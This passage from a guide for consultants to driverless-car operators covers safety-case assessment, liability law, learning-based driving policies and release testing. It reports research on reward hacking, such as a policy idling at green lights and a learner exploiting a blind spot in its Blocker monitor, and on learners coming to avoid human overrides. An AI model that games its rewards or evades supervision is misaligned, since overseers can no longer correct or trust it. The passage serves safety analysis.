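| Adviser to a public authority | What the company submits or the law compels | Permits and their conditions | Rarely sees the software at work |

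The embedded engineer has the most influence over how the cars drive and the least authority to stop them, while the assessor's position is nearly the reverse. One person shouldn't hold both jobs for the same version, even on a small budget.

An authority's adviser can have great influence, but sometimes only briefly. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has no say over the testing of driverless cars on its roads. It gets one chance to give or refuse consent, when a company applies for a passenger permit. In October 2026 it had not yet published guidance on how it would decide. An adviser who helps write that guidance may affect every application, while one who arrives after consent can change much less. The committee doubted that safety studies from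 US cities would hold for London's streets, so an adviser could reasonably press for local evidence.

California regulators have more than one chance to review an expansion. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operating domain for Waymo in November 2025, and Waymo then asked the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that domain.

### What UL 4600 asks of an assessor

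Clients often use "independent assessment" as if it had one agreed meaning. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is for judging a driverless vehicle's safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. To claim conformance, a developer needs both a self-assessment and an independent one, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*.

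The independent assessor can be one of the developer's own employees. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, describes the assessor's job as mainly auditing whether the safety case is complete and each claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts within the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the safety case, and the developer need not show outsiders any technical information. The guide dates from September 2021, and UL lists external and independent assessment among the subjects revised in the second edition of March 2022, so a consultant should check these points in the current edition.

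UL Standards & Engagement states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for ethical release decisions. A client that hires a UL 4600 assessor therefore still has to decide how much risk its cars may impose.

A client can ask for more than the minimum. UL Solutions' *SOTIF Functional Safety Automotive Brochure* (2024), a sales document from a company that performs such assessments, offers experts who review documents, interview staff and examine source code. A consultant can cite the brochure if told that outsiders never see the code.

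### What the auditors saw at Waymo

Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its programmes for managing its safety case and for remote assistance. According to Waymo (2025), over several months the auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff about how they applied the policies, and spent several days watching the remote assistance operation. They confirmed that the safety case programme followed an international standard, ISO 15026-2, and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and that the remote assistance programme followed another AVSC guide.

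Waymo does not mention source code, raw logs, training data or test drives in its account of these audits. It also doesn't say that it withheld them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors asked for them. The audit result is decent evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure for building its safety argument and that its staff follow it. It is weak evidence about any particular version of the software, since a company can follow a good procedure and still miss a hazard.

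An earlier TÜV SÜD review, of how Waymo works with police and fire crews, dealt more directly with the cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes a statement that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests of the driving system's ability to recognise officers' instructions and deal with active accident scenes. A consultant should want similar access for other subjects.

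Waymo chose the auditor and announced the results. Its head of safety best practices said in Waymo (2024) that the company had spent years informing industry best practices, so TÜV SÜD may have checked Waymo partly against advice that Waymo helped to shape. Still, the company says it was the first in its field to complete independent audits of these two programmes, which suggests that its rivals had shown outsiders even less.

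### Who answers when a car causes harm

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) warns of a "liability gap", in which victims bear their own losses because the system is too complex for the law to assign those losses to the manufacturer, operator or user. Britain and California both try to prevent confusion by making a particular company responsible in advance.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to the law firm CMS's briefing, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. For cars with nobody in charge on board, the Act also provides for a licensed operator who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The minister may suspend an authorisation if,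 for example, the car commits a traffic infraction.

Britain had not yet brought this part of the scheme into force in autumn 2026. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on the draft ended only on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Shoosmiths' *New scheme to fast track AV trials in 2026* gives 2027 as the date for full implementation.

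For now, the answer depends on which legal route a company has taken. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 in cars with a licensed driver, who must stay ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout, as Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since 15 May, but no operator had finished its first stage in London by early September. Cars in a driverless pilot must also be listed under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026). Under that Act, if a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

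California puts the duty on the permit holder, which its rules call the manufacturer even if the public knows it as the operator. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. A DMV spokesman quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The company must forward each notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, and may lose its permit if it doesn't, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026). These duties are owed to the regulator, so an injured person seeking compensation must still rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

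### What the consultant answers for

None of these rules makes the consultant the responsible company, but the consultant has legal duties of their own. In England, a contract for professional services normally includes a duty to use reasonable care and skill, not a guarantee that the cars will be safe. A court would ask what a competent specialist would have done, which is hard to say in a field this young, though published standards give the judge a starting point. If a consultant vouches for how a version handles funeral processions without running the paired test, and competent specialists routinely run it, the client may have a good claim.

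An injured stranger has a harder case against the consultant. The stranger must show that the consultant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. This is easier to show if the consultant had a veto than if they only commented on a draft, so more control brings more legal exposure. A written objection that the company overruled is a strong defence. English law also prevents a business from using a contract to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Many professional insurance policies were written for mistakes in office work, so the consultant should make sure that theirs covers bodily harm from driverless cars.

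The 2024 Act will add criminal risks once the relevant part is in force. The minister will be able to summon anyone who has done paid work for a regulated company "in whatever capacity", which includes consultants. Anyone summoned who refuses to answer without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly gives a misleading answer, can go to prison for up to two years. Anyone who destroys or alters safety information to keep it from the minister faces up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if doing so hid a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. These powers help an honest consultant whose client would rather they stayed silent, but only if the minister knows there is something to ask about.

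### The moral crumple zone

People also assign blame outside the law. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Many accounts of both stressed human error, although the operators and pilots had confusing information from their instruments. In cars, the obvious candidate for such blame is the person behind the wheel, such as the Uber test driver whom Arizona prosecuted after a fatal crash in 2018.

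Unlike a pilot in a failing aircraft, a consultant has time to think, put limits in writing and turn the job down. But a consultant can still be blamed for a system they had little control over. Future regulations may require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the minister, and the Act itself doesn't say that this person must be an employee. If the company gives false safety information, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides that the nominated person also commits the offence, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The company has a similar defence, but a court must ignore it when deciding whether the nominated person is guilty, so in principle the company could be acquitted while its nominee is convicted.

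A nominee who couldn't see the logs would struggle to prove diligence. The Act requires the nominee's consent, and a consultant should refuse to give it without full access and the power to correct what the company submits.

A consultant is more likely to be blamed because of a press release. Suppose the invented operator gives her four days and a set of slides summarising the tests of a new version. She writes that the results meet the company's targets. The operator announces that an outside expert has assessed the software, and three weeks later a car hits a cyclist in a situation the slides left out. She may well be safe in court, because she did competently what the contract asked. But the newspapers name her, and the company can say it relied on an expert. The public holds her responsible for a version she had no authority to stop and no means of examining properly.

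She could have prevented much of this by listing on the first page what she had not examined, and by forbidding the operator to cite her report without that page. She should also have reserved the right to keep copies of her work after the contract ended, since she may need them years later.

Some consultants deserve part of the blame they get. A consultant who has the logs, sees a fault and keeps quiet to protect her next contract has enough control to act on the fault, so her advisory role is a poor excuse.

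## Steering what the system learns

People steer a neural network indirectly, by choosing what it is trained on and how its performance is scored, because nobody can edit a trained network the way a programmer edits a rule. A consultant who wants the cars to behave differently has to work through those choices.

A driving policy is the part of the software that turns a view of the scene into the car's next move. Developers train driving policies in two main ways, which they often combine. In imitation learning, a computer adjusts θ until the policy's choices match what human drivers did in recordings. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward function scores every step. The computer then adjusts θ to raise the total score. With imitation learning, nobody has to define good driving, but the policy also copies the drivers' bad habits.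 Reinforcement learning exposes the policy to the results of its own mistakes, but someone has to write the reward function.

| What people can change | In imitation learning | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which drivers, streets and recoveries the recordings contain | Which roads and traffic the simulator reproduces |
| Labels | Which action counts as correct in each recorded scene | Which events count as collisions or violations |
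| Training goal | How heavily an error in each kind of scene counts | The points for progress and the penalties for harm |
| Simulated situations | Near misses that the recordings lack | How often rare events, such as funeral processions, occur |

A consultant who can't make these changes directly should at least see each one and the reason for it.

### How small errors compound

Plain imitation trains a policy to predict what a human driver would do in a given scene. But when the policy drives, its own actions determine which scene comes next. Human drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it, and a policy that does drift may not have learned how.

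*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier bound on the damage. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step gets a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations that the human expert encounters, its expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

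A minute of driving at ten decisions a second has T = 600 steps. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0001 × 600² = 36, equivalent to 36 worst-case steps.

The figure of 36 is an average over many minutes, in the worst case where all the policy's errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.0001 over 600 steps then means a 6% chance of an error at the start. If the policy never recovers, it loses all 600 steps, so the expected loss is 0.06 × 600 = 36. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected loss is about 18, because the first error, when there is one, comes halfway through on average. In both cases, most minutes contain no error and a few go badly wrong.

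Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, collects the missing examples:

1. An expert drives, and the computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The computer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
4. The team repeats steps 2 and 3 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

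The method was tested on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. If a policy has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uεT, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 600, the bound is 0.06 if the expert can recover at once (u = 1) and 0.6 if recovery adds as much loss as ten bad steps (u = 10).

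The drop from 36 to 0.06 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The second ε covers the situations the policy itself gets into, which are often harder, so a developer may not get it down to 0.0001. There are also some mistakes no expert can recover from. For example, u may be close to T once a car has pulled out in front of a lorry.

Theorists still disagree about how bad plain imitation has to be. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that its total error can also stay proportional to T if training uses a different measure of error, the logarithmic loss. This result assumes, among other things, that the network can match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) found a much worse case, in which actions vary continuously, as steering does. The error of a smooth, deterministic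 policy can then grow exponentially with T, even in a system where small disturbances would die out on their own. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this, as can training on expert driving that is varied enough.

The second result seems closer to driving, though it also describes a worst case. A consultant can act without settling the dispute. Recordings of drivers correcting a drift are probably more useful than another thousand hours of perfect lane-keeping, and a policy's match with recorded drivers is weak evidence of how it will drive.

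### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also match the recordings by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. A policy that brakes only when the light is on therefore scores well in training, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

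Extra information can therefore make driving worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment in a realistic video game, in which one of two otherwise identical policies also received the car's recent path:

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
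| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the extra information drove worse on every measure, even though it predicted human drivers better. The collision figures varied a lot between runs, but a team that looked only at prediction accuracy, in the first row, would have picked the policy that drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it contains a policy for each subset. They then find the right subset by asking an expert about the situations where these policies disagree most, or by letting the policies drive and comparing their rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified settings, where they had added the misleading cue themselves. The problem remains after several such fixes. *Deploying Embodied Model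 with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a persistent hazard of imitation learning and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another. One well-known instance is a policy that sees its own speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

The paired scenes that measure tracking also work here. An engineer keeps the pedestrian in both scenes and turns the dashboard light on in one and off in the other. A sound policy brakes in both.

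### Rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. In 13 of the 19, the reward function rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as results. Scoring how a car drives can speed up training, but it encourages worse driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

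They also compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

A finer test shows how much risk a reward function tolerates. Let G be the total score of a trip, and let p be the chance of success at which driving scores the same, on average, as staying parked:

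G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives one point per mile and deducts 20 for a collision. On a ten-mile trip, success scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked scores 0. Driving and parking have the same average score if the car completes 60% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest. Over ten such trips, it would drive 80 miles and crash four times, so driving scores higher than parking for any car that crashes less than once every 20 miles.

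If a reward function gives one point per mile, the crash penalty equals the number of miles per crash at which driving scores the same as staying parked. The hypothetical operator has about six collisions per million miles, or one every 167,000 miles. The penalty would therefore need to be about 167,000 points for a car with a worse record than the operator's to score below a parked one.

None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this matters less.)

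Penalties for crashing are kept low for a practical reason: an untrained policy crashes constantly, so if the penalty is too high, it learns to stay parked and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty first, then starting training with a lower one and raising it as the driving gets better. Researchers more often adjust the numbers until the result looks right. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues did this. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) still follows this practice, reporting values of 2, 10 and 50 for good, unsafe and critical behaviour, chosen after "empirical fine-tuning".

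These were research projects, so they don't show what a robotaxi company's reward function contains. A consultant should ask for the formula and use it to score the two trips, which takes an afternoon at most.

### A simpler reward function

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in simulation. An older reward function, from a system called Roach, gave points at every moment for keeping to a recommended speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect more points at the next red.

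The replacement rewards progress along the route and little else:

reward = percentage of route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward while the car is breaking a rule, for example by speeding. A collision ends the trip, so the car earns no further reward. Since a whole route is worth only 100 points, waiting at a light earns nothing.

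Jaeger and colleagues used a driving score based on route completion, with a deduction for every infraction. At the usual batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each adjustment of θ, the simple function scored 21 and Roach's scored 34. With batches four times as large, the simple function scored 38 and Roach's scored 2. With far more training, the simple function reached 64. The simulator gave these policies perfect information about their surroundings, so the test did not cover mistakes in perception.

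The new function closes the loophole at the green light, but it doesn't deal with risk. Under the published formula, a car that crashes halfway collects about 50 points and loses one, while a parked car gets 0, so the function would fail Knox and colleagues' first comparison. Jaeger and colleagues keep the final penalty small on purpose, so that an untrained system doesn't learn to avoid driving. That may be sensible for training, but a high score under such a function isn't evidence that the risk is acceptable, so risk has to be judged in release testing.

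### What an override teaches

When a safety driver takes over during training, the car carries out a different action from the one the policy chose. The effect on later behaviour depends on how the training algorithm handles the difference. The policy might learn to avoid places where people intervene, or to rely on being rescued, neither of which a developer wants.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Fetching then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

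Two standard algorithms respond differently. Both keep an estimate, Q, of the future reward for each action in each situation, and after every step they move this estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the Q of the action that actually comes next

γ is a discount on later rewards, set to 1 in this example. A car in training can take a detour, which earns 0.6, or enter a narrow street, which earns nothing at first. In the street, driving through earns 1 and stopping earns 0. The safety driver forces a stop half the time.

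Both algorithms learn that driving through is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning takes the higher of the two, so it values entering the street at 1, whatever the safety driver does. Sarsa averages over what happened and arrives at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. As a result, the Q-learning car keeps using the street, while the Sarsa car takes the detour even though nobody decided that it should.

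Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the limit, and say that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires a finite number of situations and a learner that keeps trying every action in each one. To allow that, the system must sometimes ignore an interruption, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a public road, even though it happens less and less often as training continues.

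Indifference to overrides also has a drawback. If the safety driver stops the Q-learning car because children are playing in the street, the car learns nothing from the override. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, in which case there is nothing to learn. A developer whose reward function omits the children needs another way to make the car learn from the override.

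*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes policy-gradient methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible by default. Jaeger and colleagues trained their policies with a policy-gradient algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the effect of overrides on learning depends on which next action goes into the calculation. A version of Sarsa that uses the action the policy would have chosen, instead of the one the car carried out, ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. At the other extreme, methods that compare only the total scores of whole policies can favour policies that avoid supervision.

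A manager who always picks the version with the fewest takeovers per mile is doing something similar by hand. That version may be the safest, or it may avoid the streets where safety drivers are nervous. The manager could find out which by comparing the candidate versions' routes.

### A person watching every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to make a system learn the right lesson from human overrides. In three Atari games, they classed certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the supervision permanently.

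In Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were easy to recognise, the Blocker stopped all of them. Without supervision, the learner caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker for that game had failed after 16 million frames, when the learner learned to score by dying in a corner of the screen that the Blocker misclassified. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Correcting labels may therefore be one of the best uses of a consultant's time, if the consultant has access to them.

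The human time required is easy to calculate:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. The total was this low because the system was still untrained and attempted catastrophes often. If it had already learned to avoid most of them, with one attempt every 100,000 frames, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

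The better a driving system is, the longer it takes to collect examples of its faults. If a fault occurs once in a million miles, the hypothetical operator's fleet would need to drive 120 million miles, which would take nearly five years, to produce 120 examples. Engineers therefore have to create most examples of rare faults in simulation or find ways to learn more from each real one.

### Learning from takeovers on the road

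*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using 11,162 real takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each record covers the 30 seconds before and after the takeover. Most of the takeovers involved navigation, lane changes or obstacles.

The obvious method, training the policy to copy what the drivers did, also teaches it their mistakes. Drivers often take over late, and sometimes needlessly, so the policy learns to swerve late and to abandon good plans.

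Ren and colleagues therefore rewrote some of the training examples. For each moment before a takeover, they generated more than 100 alternative paths. Some made the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others varied the car's own plans. A separate network, trained on the driving records, scored them all. The best alternative replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher. About a third of the examples in that window changed.

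They then let the policies drive in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers:

| Policy | Scenes passed |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70.87% |
| After copying the drivers | 75.30% |
| After training on the rewritten lessons | 81.60% |

This is good evidence that takeovers contain useful information and that copying them wastes some of it. It is weaker evidence about driving on real roads, because the other vehicles in the scenes follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. Passing a scene mainly means that the car hit nothing, and even the best policy failed almost one in five.

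Other teams collect takeovers in simulation. Ren and colleagues cite CoReVLA (2025) and TakeVLA. CoReVLA learns from human drivers who take over in a simulator. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) presents TakeVLA as a way to improve a pre-trained driving model with expert takeovers. Simulated takeovers are safer to collect, but they don't show how a startled driver behaves in traffic.

All these methods depend on somebody intervening. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, in which the driver could have stopped the car but did nothing. Ren and colleagues' scoring network treats driving without a takeover as a good example, so the system learns to imitate any mistake the driver missed. A driverless car has no driver to object, so someone has to label a trip like the one through the funeral procession as a failure before retraining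 can help.

### When a fix breaks something else

The system uses the same numbers, θ, in every situation. Retraining that adjusts θ to improve driving in one kind of scene also changes numbers that other behaviour depends on. The training goal doesn't protect that behaviour unless the old scenes are still in the data. Engineers call the loss of behaviour that used to work a regression.

Saunders and colleagues saw this happen within a single training run. In a version of Pong where the learner received large penalties but nobody blocked its actions, it never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. After it mastered the game with a Blocker in place, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and three in ten. Once it rarely encountered catastrophes, it began to forget how bad they were. The problem disappeared only when the researchers stopped the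 learning and removed the randomness from its choices.

A driving system can get worse without new data. Jaeger and colleagues raised one setting in the older Roach system, the size of each adjustment to θ, by a factor of 25, and its driving score fell from 22 to 2. A consultant who reviews only changes to the data and the reward function would have missed the cause.

The overall pass rate can rise while the rate for some kinds of scene falls. In Ren and colleagues' test, copying the drivers raised the overall pass rate but lowered it from 86.94% to 84.90% (213 to 208 of 245) in scenes where another car cuts in, and from 40.82% to 38.78% (20 to 19 of 49) in scenes where the car must get around an obstacle despite oncoming traffic. A drop of one scene is too small to support a conclusion. A drop of five could also be chance, but it is enough to make the lost scenes worth watching individually.

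The basic test is to run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of scenes and compare the results scene by scene. Suppose the invented operator has 1,000 scenes, and the new version fails 27 that the old one passed but passes 29 that the old one failed. Comparing only the totals, 970 passes for the old version and 972 for the new, would show a small improvement and miss the 27 new failures.

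Some of those failures may be noise, since simulated traffic varies. If both versions passed every scene 97% of the time, chance would produce about 29 new failures. The engineers should run each of the 27 scenes again, perhaps 20 times with each version. A scene that the old version passes 20 times and the new one 12 times is almost certainly a regression. Jaeger and colleagues also repeated the training, averaging most of their results over five training runs with three evaluations each. Repeating the training shows whether a method is reliable, but the cars will receive only one of the resulting versions, so the engineers still need to test that version separately.

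The choice of test scenes matters as much as the number of runs. Ren and colleagues tested driving only in scenes from takeovers, so their tests couldn't show whether ordinary driving got worse. A good test set includes many routine trips and every past failure. The scenes behind Waymo's recall over stopped school buses, for example, should stay in the set permanently. The set should also include scenes that look similar to each fixed failure but don't call for the new behavior, such as the ordinary line of cars with headlights on from the funeral test.

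Simulated traffic should react to the car, but it must present both versions with the same challenge. *CrashDojo* (2026) describes a method that chooses another vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre from patterns in accident data and fixes both before the test. During the test, that vehicle adapts its path to the car's plans while still attempting the chosen manoeuvre.

The consultant should keep some scenes secret, because engineers who see a failed scene tend to add it to the training data. Even a version that passes 50 out of 50 procession scenes could fail about 6% of such scenes in the long run.

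If the regression is real, the engineers can put more of the old scenes back into the training data, or retrain a smaller part of the network, as Ren and colleagues did by adjusting only the parts that propose and select a path. If neither works before the next release is due, the operator may do better to keep the old version and route its cars around funerals for another six weeks.

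## Deciding whether a version may be released

After retraining, somebody has to decide whether the cars may run the new version. Engineers usually run the least expensive tests first. They try the version on prepared scenes, then on recordings of past trips and in simulated traffic, and then on real streets with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. They gather the results into a safety case, and a manager approves or refuses the release.

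### Scenario tests

In a scenario test, engineers put the version in a defined situation, on a closed track or in a simulator, and compare its response with a criterion they set beforehand. For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead, and the car must stop without touching her. The engineers then vary the distance, the light, her walking speed and other variables. Ten variables with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million combinations. At 30 seconds per scenario, one computer running in real time would need more than nine years to run them all, but a thousand computers would finish in under four days.

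If a car runs on hand-written rules and brakes correctly at 30 and 40 miles an hour, an engineer can often argue that it will also brake correctly at 35, because the same lines of code cover all three speeds. That argument is much weaker for a neural network, which may respond differently after a small change that no engineer would think important. Testing many closely spaced conditions makes an undetected failure less likely but can't rule it out.

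A scenario result is more useful when someone combines it with how often the situation occurs:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × share of encounters that the version mishandles

The invented operator's cars meet 91 funeral processions a year, or 3.6 per million miles. If a version mishandles 6% of them, it fails five or six times a year. Engineers can add up such figures for every situation on their list, but the total leaves out any situation missing from the list, however often it occurs on the road.

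### Replay and simulation

In a replay, engineers run the new version on sensor recordings from past drives. This is an easy way to find out whether it detects a cyclist that the old version missed, but it is a poor test of driving. If the new version brakes where the old one drove on, the recording from then on no longer shows the street from where the car would be. The traffic also doesn't react to the braking, just as it doesn't react in Ren and colleagues' reconstructed scenes.

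A simulator with reactive traffic avoids this problem but introduces others. If it gives the version a ready-made list of nearby objects, as in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, the test skips perception. If it generates camera images instead, the network may respond to quirks in the images that real streets don't have. Engineers can check for this by staging the same scene on a track and in the simulator and comparing, for example, where the car stops.

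A billion simulated miles without a death impress clients, but they put an upper limit only on the death rate in the simulator. If the simulated city has no funeral processions, no amount of driving there will reveal that the version can't recognise one.

### Supervised road tests

Suppose the operator tests each version for two weeks in 20 cars with safety drivers, and each car covers 200 miles a day. That makes 56,000 miles with real sensors, rain and impatient drivers. A fault that occurs every 5,000 miles would show up about 11 times, but the test would often miss rarer events. At the fleet's usual rate, the expected number of collisions during the test would be one third, and the chance of meeting no funeral processions would be four in five.

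When the safety driver takes over and brakes during a road test, nobody sees what the car would have done, so engineers have to simulate the next few seconds to judge whether it would have hit something. The test result therefore depends partly on the simulator that the test was supposed to check. A consultant should ask for both the total number of takeovers and the number the engineers judged to matter, and should look at some of the takeovers they dismissed.

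### What a clean record can rule out

Let λ be the true rate of some event per mile. If the rate is constant and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without the event is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. The record doesn't rule out lower rates, including ones that nobody would accept.

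The United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. To bring the bound down to that rate, a fleet needs about 238 million miles without a death, which would take the invented operator 9.5 years. The requirement rises as the national death rate falls. The federal government's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths, which would require 250 million miles, or ten years. A single death along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so matching the 2023 rate would take 376 million miles, or 15 years.

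A version drives only 2.9 million miles in the six weeks before it is replaced. Even if nobody dies in that time, its record can rule out only death rates above about one per million miles, which is roughly 80 times the human rate. A version ten times as deadly as the average American driver would have a 69% chance of killing nobody before it was replaced.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known form of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

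| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths at all | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show a death rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of succeeding if it is) | 11 billion | 500 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers and regulators needed other methods. Fewer miles are enough to test for more common events. They calculated 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash, which are closer to the distance one version drives.

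Their calculation treats the fleet as one unchanging system. Retraining changes the network, so the count of miles restarts at every release unless there is a good reason to keep the old ones. The assumption that miles are independent is also doubtful, because all 500 cars share the same θ and can fail in the same way on the first icy morning of the year. Three million clean miles in summer give little evidence about how the cars will drive on ice.

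### Counting the miles of earlier versions

Adding up the miles of successive versions assumes that the newest is no worse than the earlier ones at whatever the miles are used to demonstrate. Suppose nine versions in a row have driven 26 million miles without a serious crash. The rule of three gives an upper bound on their average rate of about 0.12 serious crashes per million miles. If the first eight were nearly perfect and the ninth has a serious crash every two million miles, the whole record would still have a 24% chance of being clean. The pooled figure would then understate the current version's risk by a factor of more than four.

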